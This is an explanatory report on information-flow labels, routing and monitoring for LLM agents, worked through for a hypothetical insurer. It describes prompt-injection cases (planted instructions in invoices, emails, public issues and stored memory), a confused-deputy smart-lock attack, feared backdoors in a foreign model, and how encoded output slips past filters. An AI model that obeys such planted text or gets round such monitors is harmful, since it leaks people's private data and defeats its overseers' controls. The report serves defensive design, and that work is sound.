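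In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found that none let users label data by how far they trusted it. They attribute this to the effort involved and to most people not thinking about data in terms of lattices and provenance. That seems a good reason to leave labelling to administrators and software, rather than make a claims handler choose an integrity level for every email.

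Some data will still have no label, and designs differ on how to handle it. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that treats undeclared content as untrusted and public. This is a safe default for integrity but not for secrecy, because a folder of claim files that someone forgot to declare would count as public. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) marks such data "Unknown" instead. The agent may work with it, but the system blocks any action that depends on the missing label unless an approved routine can supply it.

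The insurer could also give unlabelled data the strictest secrecy label and the lowest integrity label. That is the safest default, but one unlabelled price list would then stop a model from answering a routine question. APPA's default is nearly as safe and delays such disruption until the label matters.

To illustrate the last row of the table, suppose the insurer tunes D on three years of claim files. Training computes the new weights from those files, so by Denning's rule the weights are Confidential + Medical. Every answer D gives depends on the weights and therefore starts at that label too, so D can no longer write an Internal letter template unless someone declassifies it. The files also contain text by claimants, which makes the tuned D Low until the insurer has tested it again. Putting a few example files in D's context instead would avoid both problems, because the insurer can clear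 the context afterwards.

### How labels combine

Secrecy labels combine by Denning's ⊕ and integrity labels by the low-water mark's minimum, so a text that draws on objects 1 to n has the label

(λ₁ ⊕ … ⊕ λₙ, min(ω₁, …, ωₙ))

Offices often control access with lists of readers instead of levels. A shorter list is stricter, so combining two secrecy labels means keeping only the people who are on both lists. Microsoft gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales figures. The other is from Marco, who would like to know the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. After the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label

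{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send Marco a reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, her email's label would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco} and the reply's label {Alex, Marco}, so the agent could have sent it. The label here prevents an ordinary mistake rather than an attack, and no one has to check whether the reply mentions sales.

In Microsoft's second example, an attacker opens an issue (a public comment thread) in a public code repository and asks for information from a private one. A coding agent with access to both might post the private information as a reply. The labelling scheme marks content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. Once an agent has read both, its context is private and untrusted, and the policy stops it from posting publicly. An agent that works only on public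 repositories, or only on private ones, can finish without interruption.

This is looser than "no write down", which would keep private data out of public channels however reliable the context was. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams chat channel is loose in the same way. It allows any message from a trusted context and compares the channel's members with the permitted readers only when the context is untrusted. This policy prevents an attacker from triggering a leak, but a confused model can still cause one. If the mail tool used the same policy and both emails counted as trusted, Marco would get the sales figures.

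Denning's point that information can flow without being copied applies to actions too. If D sends a standard letter only to claimants whose medical reports mention surgery, the envelope alone reveals the surgery. *SPA* tracks this with a label for the current branch of the agent's plan. Every step inside an "if" takes on the label of the data the condition tested, and every step inside a loop takes on that of the list the loop runs through.

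### Why the whole context gets one label

A model's context might hold fifty public paragraphs and one medical one. Each passage is easy to label on its way in, for example by the website it came from. But the model processes its context as one stream, and any passage can affect any word of the answer, so it is hard to find out which passages shaped the answer. Giving the whole context the medical label seems wasteful, since the answer may use only the public paragraphs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the choice of which parts of a context to label separately as an open challenge.

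The most recent attempt is *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a tool that examines attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text. The paper proves that, to a first approximation, an input can affect the answer only if it receives attention. But models also attend to a lot that they don't use, and an input that receives little attention can still decide the answer. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate real use, and sets its cut-off to miss only a chosen share of the real influences.

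In calls to models from 2,103 families of open-source programs, 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the answer, so the crude rule was right about the large majority. In a test on an agent under attack, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the real influences. It also works on closed models, because an open model can reread the closed model's recorded prompt and answer. The insurer could use B to reread A's prompts and answers.

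Sightline's guarantee is an average, though, and it holds only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the cut-off, which an attacker's text may not. The insurer could use Sightline to help a person decide which blocked messages to review first, but a 3.9% miss rate is too high for removing the Medical category automatically.

NeuroTaint, a tool from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), traces influence through records of what an agent did. It found 93.5% of the flows in a benchmark built for this purpose. Most of the flows it missed either kept a text's meaning but not its wording, as in a two-sentence summary of a medical history, or crossed from one session to another, as in stored memory.

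### Restoring labels at the edge

Hempel and colleagues don't try to follow data through the model at all. Their monitor, Kairos, runs outside the agent's isolated environment and sees only what goes in and what comes out. It works in four steps:

1. It records every value the agent receives from sources that the operator has declared trusted, and every word it receives from sources declared sensitive.
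2. When the agent tries to change a file or send a request, Kairos picks out the values that steer the action, such as a recipient or a command. Each must match a recorded trusted value, ignoring capitals and spaces.
3. It searches the whole action for recorded sensitive words and checks that the destination may receive them.
4. It releases the action if both checks pass and refuses it if an explicit rule forbids it. Otherwise it holds the action, and another language model or a person decides later.

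At the insurer, a payment would go through if the account number came from the list of approved garages, but would be put on hold if the number appeared only in an email.

While Kairos holds an action, the agent continues as if the action had happened, working on a private copy of its files. In one example, an online guide tells a coding agent to install a small script that runs whenever the agent saves its work to a repository. Many honest guides do the same, so Kairos holds the change. The script soon runs and tries to send out a private key, which makes its purpose clear.

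On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions, Kairos cut the attackers' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. With no attack under way, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks, compared with 82.7% without Kairos. When Kairos instead refused everything it would normally have delayed, the agent completed only 42.7%, and security didn't measurably improve. An attacker who kept rewriting the planted text succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The attacks that still worked targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions.

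Matching values works well for account numbers and addresses but badly for prose. If B rewords a diagnosis, step 3 may find nothing, and Kairos will then treat the text as harmless. Failing to recognise a trusted value only wastes some time, because Kairos holds an action it could have released, but failing to recognise sensitive data lets the data out. Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't disguise values on purpose, and the insurer can't assume that about B. Kairos is therefore a good way to protect the payments ledger, but for medical files the insurer still needs a label on the whole context.

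### Memory that outlasts a session

Clearing a model's context removes contamination only if none of it has been saved to storage. Many agents now keep notes between sessions, and the notes often lose their labels. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forged invoice that contains an instruction to use a certain bank account for all future payments. The agent summarises the invoice into its memory. Weeks later it finds the summary, which now looks like one of its own notes, and pays the attacker.

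ClawMMU is designed to prevent this. It attaches four facts to each piece of memory: who produced it, which tasks may use it, which earlier pieces it came from, and how much authority it has. Tool results have the lowest authority, Evidence, so the model may read them but nothing in them can justify an action. A summary gets the lowest authority among its sources, and only tasks that may use all of those sources may use the summary. The invoice summary is therefore still Evidence when the model retrieves it, and the system blocks the payment because the account number traces back to that summary.

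The rule also counts the model itself as a source with the lowest authority, so everything it writes to memory stays Evidence until the owner approves it. This is stricter than the low-water mark, under which D's notes on reliable documents would stay High. The rule is stricter because planted text can steer what a model writes, but it would require many approvals in the insurer's case.

ClawMMU can also withdraw a source. Each piece of memory has a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by one when the owner revokes the piece. Anything derived from that piece stores the counter's value at the time. If the insurer discovers the forgery, the invoice's counter goes to 1, but the summary still stores 0. The next time the agent retrieves the summary, the mismatch shows that it is invalid. Nobody has to search for copies, and restoring an old backup doesn't make the summary valid again, because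 the current counters are stored elsewhere. Hu and colleagues haven't built the system yet, so there are no measurements of how well it works or how often it would interrupt people.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds and tests a system in which the main model can't read untrusted memories directly. It gets only a reference to each one, while a second model without tools searches the contents. Before the system reveals a memory to the main model or uses its contents in a sensitive action, it must show the exact text to a person or a checking model for approval. A computer-checked proof shows that untrusted memory can influence the main model only through what appears at this approval step.

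PerMIT was tested on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark that plants an instruction in one session and triggers it in a later one. Without a defence, between 0% and 80% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and type of memory. With PerMIT and a language model as the gate's checker, none did. Even when the gate approved everything, at most 10% succeeded, which suggests that much of the protection comes from PerMIT's structure rather than the gate's decisions. One of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted every attack without any defence, so its results can't show whether PerMIT improves security. The loss in usefulness varied. GPT-5.4 scored up to 99 out of 100 on ordinary memory tasks with no defence and 79 when it checked its own memories under PerMIT.

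Each approval applies to an exact value for a particular tool, whatever the purpose, date or other details of the call. If a claims handler approves a garage's account number for a €400 repair, the agent can later use the same number for a €40,000 payment without asking again. To prevent this, the insurer would need a separate limit on amounts.

PerMIT also lets users share memories, and an item needs no further approval once enough users have approved it. In simulations, this became riskier when the reviewers tended to make the same mistakes. B and C have the same weights, so ten approvals from their runs would be worth much less than ten from different models.

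### Harmless items that become sensitive together

Combining two labels gives a result only as strict as the parts require, but the combined data sometimes needs a stricter label. Database specialists call this the *aggregation problem*. Suppose the insurer has a list of claim numbers with policyholders' names, and its accountants have another list of claim numbers with the clinics it paid. Both lists are labelled Internal. Anyone with both can see which policyholders went to an addiction clinic. But Internal ⊕ Internal is still Internal, so A may read the lists together, and the information goes to A's vendor.

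The logs don't show this failure, because every label is correct and the system blocks nothing. The insurer will notice it only if someone reads the output and is surprised by it, or looks in advance for lists that share a key such as the claim number. It can then add a rule that labels any context containing both lists Confidential + Medical. Such rules cover only the combinations someone has anticipated, and a language model may make connections without being asked to.

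Stored memory makes this harder, since the two lists might enter memory in different months. Integrity has the same problem. Memory might contain one note that a certain claimant's payments go to "the usual account" and another identifying that account. A reviewer could reasonably approve each of them. Jiang and colleagues leave attacks that combine separately approved memories to future work.

Tools can be dangerous in combination too. Model Context Protocol cites the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's name for access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent is fairly safe from data theft unless it has all three. Researchers demonstrated this with a calendar, a malicious event description and a tool that runs code. A label on a single tool can't express this risk, because users often combine tools from several suppliers in one session.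 A rule against this combination has to apply to the whole session, like Microsoft's rule for private and untrusted contexts.

### Labels that only ever rise

The opposite failure is *label creep*, in which secrecy labels keep rising and integrity labels keep falling until the agent can't send anything. Suppose D answers twenty emails in one session and the third is about surgery. From then on, all of its replies are labelled Confidential + Medical, including one about opening hours. Kravchenko and colleagues proved that reading more can never remove such a block, since each new item either leaves the context's label unchanged or makes it stricter.

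Unlike aggregation, label creep is easy to spot. Actions that succeed early in a session fail later, often even though they have nothing to do with the sensitive data. The insurer can look for it by counting refusals at each point in a session and checking how many sessions end with the strictest label. Frequent requests for approval are another sign, and staff who get dozens a day will probably start to approve them without reading them.

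Splitting the work among several agents helps, because each has its own context. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated over 9,000 tasks and measured the share of tool calls made under a sensitive label. Their simulated agents only passed labels to each other and used no actual language models. The share fell when there were more agents, and when a few agents held all the sensitive tools. It rose when messages passed through intermediaries, because these picked up the labels. For this reason, an arrangement with one central coordinator was among the worst, though it is an obvious way to organise the insurer's four models.

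Direct links between all agents avoid the intermediaries, but someone has to monitor the links. Five agents need 10 links and twenty need 190. Label creep persisted even with ideal connections, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a way to lower labels.

APPA offers a blocked agent several ways to continue. One is to open a *branch*, a temporary copy of the conversation that starts with the same label. When the branch reads the risky material, its label gets worse but the original's doesn't change. The agent can then discard the branch or have it return an answer in a form fixed beforehand, such as a number within set limits or a choice from a short list. At the insurer, a branch of D could read a claimant's email and return only a claim number and one of six claim types. A planted instruction could still make it return the wrong type, so the insurer has to decide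 whether to rely on the answer.

APPA can also request permission from a person or an approved program for one exact action. The permission expires with that action and leaves the label unchanged. Finally, an approved program can produce a cleaned version of the data, for example with the names removed. When APPA blocks an action, it tells the agent which of these options would work.

APPA also checks actions before they start, which matters for tools that read and send in a single step. One test tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company. A system that checked only the agent's current label would allow this, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. APPA works out what the label would be after the read and blocks the call.

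Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 test episodes with three models. In the 1,320 episodes with APPA's full protection, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks, depending on the model and the test. The episodes repeat the same 44 task designs, so they aren't independent, and the upper limit on the true success rate of such attacks is higher than the roughly 0.23% (at 95% confidence) that independent episodes would give.

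The clearest evidence that the recovery features help comes from a set of long office tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of them with all of APPA's features, 56.5% without branches, and 35.0% without suggestions for getting past a block. No attack succeeded in any of these versions, so the recovery features made the agent more useful without visibly weakening security.

APPA did worst on tasks involving poisoned memory, where it completed only 71 of 150 under ordinary prompts. A version of FIDES that the researchers configured themselves completed all 150 but didn't check what passed from memory to the user. When the researchers prompted the models to follow instructions embedded in the data, 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded against that version and none succeeded against APPA.

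## Choosing a model for each task

Once the models and the data have labels, the insurer can choose a model mostly by comparing labels. A task's *inputs* are everything that enters the model's context, including the instructions. Its *effects* are whatever the answer can change before someone checks it, such as a file or a bank balance.

### The routing rule

The choice takes five steps:

1. Combine the labels of the inputs. Their joint secrecy label is λ = λ₁ ⊕ … ⊕ λₙ, and their joint integrity label is ω = min(ω₁, …, ωₙ).
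2. Drop every model whose secrecy label doesn't dominate λ.
3. Let r be the highest integrity label among the things the answer can change. Drop every model whose integrity label is below r.
4. Choose among the remaining models by ability and cost.
5. Label the answer with λ and with the lower of ω and the chosen model's integrity label.

In symbols, step 4 picks a model m from the set

E = {m : λ(m) ≥ λ and ω(m) ≥ r}

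and the answer then has the label (λ, min(ω, ω(m))).

This procedure is built from the older rules and is not a published standard. Step 2 is "no read up" and step 3 is "no write up". Step 5 combines Denning's ⊕ with the low-water mark. Only step 4 has no counterpart in those rules, because Bell and LaPadula asked whether a given program may have access, not which of several programs should do a job.

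A model's secrecy label is the highest secrecy level it may read, so a run starts at λ. If D translates a public leaflet, the translation is Public, even though D could have read medical files.

The write rules still apply to the finished answer. An answer based on Low inputs is Low no matter which model wrote it. So if ω is below r, the insurer can stop before step 2, because no model can produce an acceptable answer.

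### Five tasks at the insurer

| Task | Inputs combined | Integrity needed (r) | Models allowed | Choice | Label of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a public leaflet | Public, High | Low | A, B, C, D | C | Public, Low |
| Summarise medical claims | Confidential + Medical, High | Low | D | D | Confidential + Medical, High |
| Draft code for the payment system | Confidential, High | High | D | None: D isn't able | – |
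| Answer a customer | Internal, Low | Low | A, B, D | A | Internal, Low |
| Approve a routine payout | Confidential + Medical, High | High | D | D | Confidential + Medical, High |

The leaflet needs only a Low model because a translator proofreads the draft. B and C have the same weights and should translate equally well, so the choice between them depends on price. C also takes up no room on the insurer's servers. If the translation went straight onto the website, r would be High and only A and D would qualify.

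The medical summaries go to D because B lost its Medical category under the risk index. D is small, but the insurer has tested it on this kind of work.

The customer wants to know whether a policy covers a burst pipe. The model needs the customer's message, which is Low, and the policy record, which is Internal. A is the most capable of the three models allowed. If the insurer used only levels, an Internal answer could never leave the company, so it also needs lists of readers. The customer is on the list for their own policy record and may receive the answer. If a neighbour's claim were also in the context, the combined list would not include the customer, and the system would block the reply.

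For a routine payout, D reads the claim record, the price table and the list of approved garages, all of which are High. Adding one email from the claimant would make ω Low, and then no model, however good, could approve the payment.

### When no allowed model is good enough

Writing code for the payment system is the one task with no suitable model. A could write it but may not read the existing code, which is Confidential. B may read the existing code, but B's output is Low. D passes both checks but isn't good enough at programming. The insurer has four options.

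**Splitting the task.** A programmer can write an Internal description of what a new module should do, with invented test data. A then writes the module from the description. The result is Internal and High, so it may go into the Confidential repository, although A can't read anything there. This works for self-contained modules, but not for a bug that depends on the surrounding code.

The insurer could **lower a label** in one of two ways. It could remove passwords and fraud thresholds from the code and declassify the rest to Internal so that A may read it, but this can't be undone once A's vendor has the code. Or it could send the new code to a separate branch, where a programmer reviews it before use. The branch needs only Low, so B qualifies, but security then depends on how good the review is.

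**Accept a weaker model.** D may be adequate for small changes that automatic tests cover well.

**Leave it to a person.** This is the obvious choice for rare or urgent changes, and it costs the most.

The insurer shouldn't raise A's secrecy label just because a task requires it. The label reflects evidence about the vendor, and a deadline doesn't change that evidence. Splitting the task seems the best default here, since A can still do the difficult part without any label changing.

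### Earlier schemes that put labels on models

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) adapts Bell–LaPadula and Biba to systems with several language models. Each model has one level, which is its clearance when it gives instructions and its classification when it receives them. A tool, which may itself be a model, carries out instructions only from subjects at its own level or higher. Models may read data only at their own level or higher and may change data only at their own level or lower. Treating tools as ordinary subjects reduces these rules to Biba's.

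The scheme is therefore about integrity. Glukhov and colleagues say that others could adapt it to secrecy, but with one level per model it can't protect both at once, and the insurer needs both. Under the scheme, many models start at the lowest level and inherit the level of whoever first prompts them. At the insurer, a run of B would then become High as soon as a senior programmer started it, whatever the evidence about B. The routing rule avoids this because B's own label limits every run. The paper proposes the scheme but reports no tests of it.

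*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents and tests SEAgent, a system that addresses something closer to the insurer's problem. SEAgent labels an agent "trusted" if it comes from a verified source and "unfiltered" otherwise. Each tool gets five labels, including how sensitive its action is and how reliable its results are. SEAgent then records who passed information to whom and compares each path with a list of forbidden patterns. One forbidden pattern is any path from an unfiltered agent to a tool whose sensitivity is above low, however many other agents lie in between.

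The indirect paths matter because of the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program that lacks a permission gets a program that has it to act on its behalf. In Ji and colleagues' example, someone installs a web search agent with hidden malicious instructions. The search agent can't open doors, but it broadcasts "Help me unlock the front door", and the household's smart lock agent obeys. SEAgent detects a path from an unfiltered agent to a highly sensitive tool and blocks the command.

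On the AgentDojo benchmark, planted instructions succeeded in 39.14% of cases against an undefended agent and in none against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack on a second benchmark, InjecAgent, which Ji and colleagues extended by adding malicious text to the agent's reference database. That database attack succeeded 50–80% of the time without a defence.

Ji and colleagues used only their third benchmark, API-Bank, to test usefulness with the rules switched on. It consists of ordinary tasks. In one version, SEAgent blocked just two legitimate tasks, both because it treated Wikipedia as unreliable. In another version, which used SEAgent's memory component, accuracy averaged 68.29%, compared with 72.97% for the undefended agent. They call this a modest difference, but on tasks with two tools accuracy fell from 74.39% to 50%.

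Three limits matter to the insurer. Ji and colleagues tested untrusted agents only through a case study, because no large benchmark exists, so labels based on origin have the least evidence behind them. They also assume that attackers can't alter a model's weights, so they don't cover the backdoors that the insurer fears in B. Finally, SEAgent allows any action that matches no pattern, whereas the routing rule excludes a model unless its labels qualify it.

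### Why permissions must shrink with each delegation

Agents often hand parts of their work to other agents. Suppose D may read every claim file and pay any approved garage, and it asks a second run of D to check one repair invoice. If the second run receives all of the first run's permissions, an instruction planted in the invoice can make use of all of them too. The second run should get permission to read that invoice and nothing else. More generally, if P is a set of permissions,

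P(sub-agent) ⊆ P(delegating agent) ∩ P(needed for the subtask)

Each subtask is also a new task under the routing rule, with its own inputs and effects, so D can't pass a medical file to B by delegating. Likewise, if C asks D to make a payment, the request is a Low input, so D's run becomes Low and can't access the ledger. The same rule would have kept the door shut in the smart lock example.

Common software for building agents doesn't enforce any of this, according to *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026). Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents' permissions. They found that none of three widely used frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, restricts by default what a hijacked agent can do with the permissions it holds. The Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules do better, because they tie each access token (a digital pass)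 to one server, but they don't narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another. Dantuluri and Sundi tested only LangGraph, and assessed the others by reading the code or the specification.

They then built a *broker*, a small program that every tool call must go through. When an agent delegates, the broker issues a new token that has fewer permissions, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. Only that agent can delegate the token further, and no delegation can widen its permissions. The broker checks tokens without consulting a language model.

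In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could take all of them when agents passed on their full permissions. With the broker, it could take an average of 1.5. The damage with the broker depends on the size of the subtask, not the size of the company. This matters more than the ratio between the two figures, which would have been larger for a bigger simulated company. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens and took only about 2.6 microseconds per decision, so speed is not a reason to avoid using one.

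As Dantuluri and Sundi expected, one attack succeeded: a thief who can impersonate the agent that owns a token can use the token. They tested with scripted agents instead of a live language model, so the study doesn't show how often narrow permissions would interfere with real work. Narrow permissions also can't prevent an agent from misusing the permissions it has. For example, an agent that may pay one garage up to €400 can still pay it €400 for a repair that never happened.

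### The router as a reference monitor

The *router* applies the routing rule and sends each request to a model. Since a mistake in it can send a medical file abroad, it should meet the standard of a reference monitor. The insurer therefore has to block every other connection to A and C, and the models must have no write access to the router's tables. Verifying the router should be feasible, because steps 1 to 3 only compare a handful of labels and fit in a few dozen lines of code.

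Many routers instead classify the text of the prompt. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) describes a routing language in commercial use with 13 kinds of detector, including one for personal data. Each detector produces a score between 0 and 1, and a score above a set threshold counts as a detection. The router takes the first route on a list whose conditions hold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would route a medical report that scores 0.49 the same way as ordinary text.

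*ComplianceGate* (2026) describes a more cautious design for regulated industries. A classifier sorts each query by difficulty and by whether it contains personal data, and queries with personal data stay on local servers. If the classifier is less than 80% confident, the router keeps the query local as a precaution. This doesn't help when the classifier is confident but wrong.

An attacker can cause such mistakes on purpose. Glukhov and colleagues proved that no filter can reliably judge a model's output by its meaning if the model can encode text and the recipient may know the code. If a filter allows some texts and forbids others, some code turns forbidden texts into allowed ones. Any allowed text could therefore be a forbidden one in disguise, so a safe filter would have to forbid everything. This proof covers outputs, while a router reads inputs. For inputs, they show only that no general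 method can predict what a program described in a prompt will do. But a router has the same practical problem, because an encoded claim file looks like noise to a classifier. The file's label is still Confidential + Medical after encoding.

Labels can also be wrong, as when a customer types a diagnosis into a chat that the insurer labelled Internal. A detector might catch this error, so the insurer can use one as long as it can only make λ stricter.

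Step 4 can use a language model safely because the model only chooses from the set E. If someone tricks that model, the insurer gets a poor or expensive answer, but no data leaks. *Policy-Governed LLM Routing with Intent Matching for Instrument Laboratories* (2026) describes a working router for students that follows this order. It checks the teacher's policy and the budget first, then picks a model by cost and by recommendations for similar questions.

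That router also keeps follow-up questions on the same model so that conversations stay coherent. The insurer can do this only while the labels allow it. If a customer chatting with A attaches a medical report, λ becomes Internal + Medical, and the rest of the conversation has to move to D.

Even a correct choice of model can reveal sensitive information. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) points out that if the route depends on sensitivity, the log of routes contains the sensitivity label. At the insurer, a log line showing that a customer's chat moved from A to D suggests a medical matter, so the log also needs a Medical label.

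### What happens when a model is down

Routers often have a list of substitutes in case a model doesn't respond. Suppose the isolated servers fail while B is working on Confidential reinsurance prices. C might be listed as the substitute because it has the same weights, so the same prompts work and the answers are just as good. Switching to C would send the prices to the foreign developer without any attack, and staff might not notice the switch.

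The list of substitutes must therefore come from E, and the router must recompute E for every request. If E is empty, the request waits or goes to a person, which engineers call *failing closed*. *Route Before Response* (2026) applies the same principle to customer service software, where a language model ranks the possible actions and ordinary code checks the top one against policy. The system keeps the second and third choices for auditors but never falls back on them. The paper treats the model's ranking as "evidence for semantic selection, not authorization".

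Failing closed will hurt the insurer most when D is down, because D is the only model allowed for three of the five tasks. A second server for D would help more than a fifth model that lacks the Medical category.

### Proving that the router kept to its rule

The insurer can inspect its own router, but many companies buy routing as a service. One such service, OpenRouter, reports more than 10 million users and over 500 models, and its customers can't see how it chooses among them. *VERIROUTER* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a dishonest router that could send a medical question to a cheap model while charging for a specialist one, add instructions to the request, or alter the answer.

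Their system lets the customer check three things about each answer:

- **The model was eligible.** The router searches a private index for earlier questions similar to the new one, and the models linked to those questions are eligible. It then supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.
- **The request arrived intact.** A second proof shows that the router kept all of the customer's messages in order and added only text from an approved collection.
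- **The answer is genuine.** The model's provider signs the request and the answer together.

On a server with 32 virtual processors, the proof of eligibility takes 21.92 seconds on average and the proof about the request takes 4.24 seconds. General-purpose proof software was about 1,300 times slower for the first proof and 100 times slower for the second. Most of the proving happens while the model is writing its answer, so it adds 4.08 seconds to the customer's average wait of 28.68 seconds per turn. If the customer stays with one model for a whole conversation, the extra delay is 0.11 seconds.

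VeriRouter proves that the router followed its policy but doesn't show that the policy is good, so an outside auditor has to approve the policy beforehand. Eligibility also depends on what a question resembles rather than on secrecy labels, so a router could send a medical file to C and still prove that it had followed its policy. Yao and colleagues also assume that the providers are honest, but the insurer can't assume that about C's developer, which could sign answers from a different model.

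The insurer gains little from such proofs while it runs its own router. If it bought routing from another company, the proofs would help with integrity but not with secrecy, because a router reads everything it forwards. The routing company would need a secrecy label, probably Internal, the same as A's vendor, and the insurer could not send it Confidential requests.

### What three American companies give to Chinese models

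The congressional report of November 2026 shows how companies make such choices. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes the report's three case studies, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere.

Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The servers are in the United States and, according to Bot Mutiny, belong to a service provider. Qwen is one of 13 models behind Airbnb's customer service agent, according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*. The chief executive said that no Chinese company has access to Airbnb's data (Bloomberg, *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

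None of the insurer's four models runs foreign weights on a domestic provider's servers, but the two labels also cover that case. Such a model would get A's secrecy label, Internal, and B's integrity label, Low. The insurer could use it to answer customers and to summarise Internal support cases for staff, but couldn't let it issue refunds unchecked.

The committees recognise that hosting matters. In a letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) warned that a company that reaches a model through a remote service may expose its prompts to systems outside its control, and that harmless fragments can add up to something sensitive. They asked Airbnb how it runs each Chinese model. According to IANS, the committees accept in a later report that user data is much less likely to go directly to China if the models run on American servers.

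DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb has paid any of their developers, so neither seems to be a paying customer of a service like C. *House lawmakers are pressing DoorDash* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that DoorDash's founder described giving lower-level AI work to Kimi K2.6, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. DoorDash's AI lab said that Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 each performed better and cost less than the Anthropic models it had used before. Performance and cost are the criteria of step 4, and they are sensible provided that something like steps 2 and 3 comes first.

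Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot base model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Composer 2's secrecy label would depend on where it runs. But customers use it to write code, so they must also give it an integrity label, and they couldn't take its origin into account without knowing it. A customer with the insurer's rules might have given Composer 2 a High integrity label because it was an American product, and let it write to the payment system.

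DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one, which is part of a larger system, could take up to six months. A router can stop using a model within seconds of a change in its label, but a company whose work depends on that model alone may be under pressure not to change the label. The insurer should therefore find and test a second eligible model for each important task before it needs one.

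## Dividing one task between a planning model and a quarantined model

The routing rule gives a whole task to one model, so a single unreliable input limits what the insurer can do with the result. One email from a claimant stopped every model from approving a routine payout, even though only the amount came from that email. Staff decide that the insurer should pay, and the insurer's records show which garage to pay. If one model plans the payment without seeing the email, and another reads the email but can't pay anyone, the plan can stay High.

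Simon Willison, who also named the lethal trifecta, described this division in 2023 as the *dual-LLM pattern*. It has three parts:

- The **planner** is a model that sees the user's request and other reliable input, and chooses which tools to use.
- The **quarantined model** reads unreliable text. It has no tools and can only return an answer.
- **Ordinary code** runs the tools and carries values between the two models. For each unreliable value, it shows the planner a name instead of the value itself.

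An instruction planted in an email then reaches only a model that can't act on it. Neither model has to recognise the attack.

### One email, step by step

Suppose A is the planner, B is the quarantined model, and neither needs to see anything above Internal. A claims handler writes, "If the newest email on claim 4471 contains the repair invoice, pay it."

1. A calls the email tool. The text of the email is Low, so the code stores it as `email_1` and shows A only that name.
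2. A asks whether `email_1` contains a repair invoice, and requires a yes or no. The code sends the question and the text to B, which answers yes.
3. The code shows A the answer, since a bare "yes" can't contain an instruction.
4. A asks for the invoice total and requires a number. B answers 400, and the code stores this as `amount_1`.
5. A looks up the garage that the insurer approved for this claim. The record is High, so A may see it.
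6. A calls the payment tool with that garage and `amount_1`. The code fills in the 400, checks the call against the insurer's policy and pays.

The amount is still Low in step 6, but the ledger is High, so the policy has to raise the amount's label deliberately. Security engineers call this *endorsement*. For example, the code could endorse any amount up to the insurer's own list price for the repair.

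Suppose the email also contains hidden instructions to send €4,000 to a different account. B may follow them, but its answer has no place for an account number, and the price check rejects 4,000. The attacker can still get B to answer yes when there is no invoice, or to give a total just below the list price. The insurer would then pay an approved garage for work it didn't do, which is still fraud but on a much smaller scale.

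### Variables and restricted answers in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes Microsoft's FIDES, whose planner chooses one action at a time and sees the result before it chooses the next. FIDES hides a result in a *variable*, like `email_1`, only if showing it would make the label of the planner's context worse. For instance, if the mail server certifies an email's date, the planner can see the date while the text stays hidden.

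Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what a variable contains. The planner can open the variable, but its context then becomes Low for the rest of the run, as under the low-water mark. Alternatively, it can send a question to the quarantined model and fix the form of the answer in advance. *Constrained decoding*, which restricts a model's output to a required form, enforces this.

FIDES includes an answer's form in the answer's label and ranks forms by how much information they can carry. Yes-or-no answers rank lowest, followed by choices from a list and then free text. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among six claim types at most about 2.6. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer labeled Low where it would reject a sentence labeled Low.

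Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the two conditions that FIDES checks before a tool runs:

- **Trusted action:** the planner's context is High, and so are the arguments that matter, such as the recipient.
- **Permitted flow:** everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it.

Tools with serious consequences must meet the first condition. Tools that send data out need to meet only one of the two conditions, so that users can deliberately share something with a new person.

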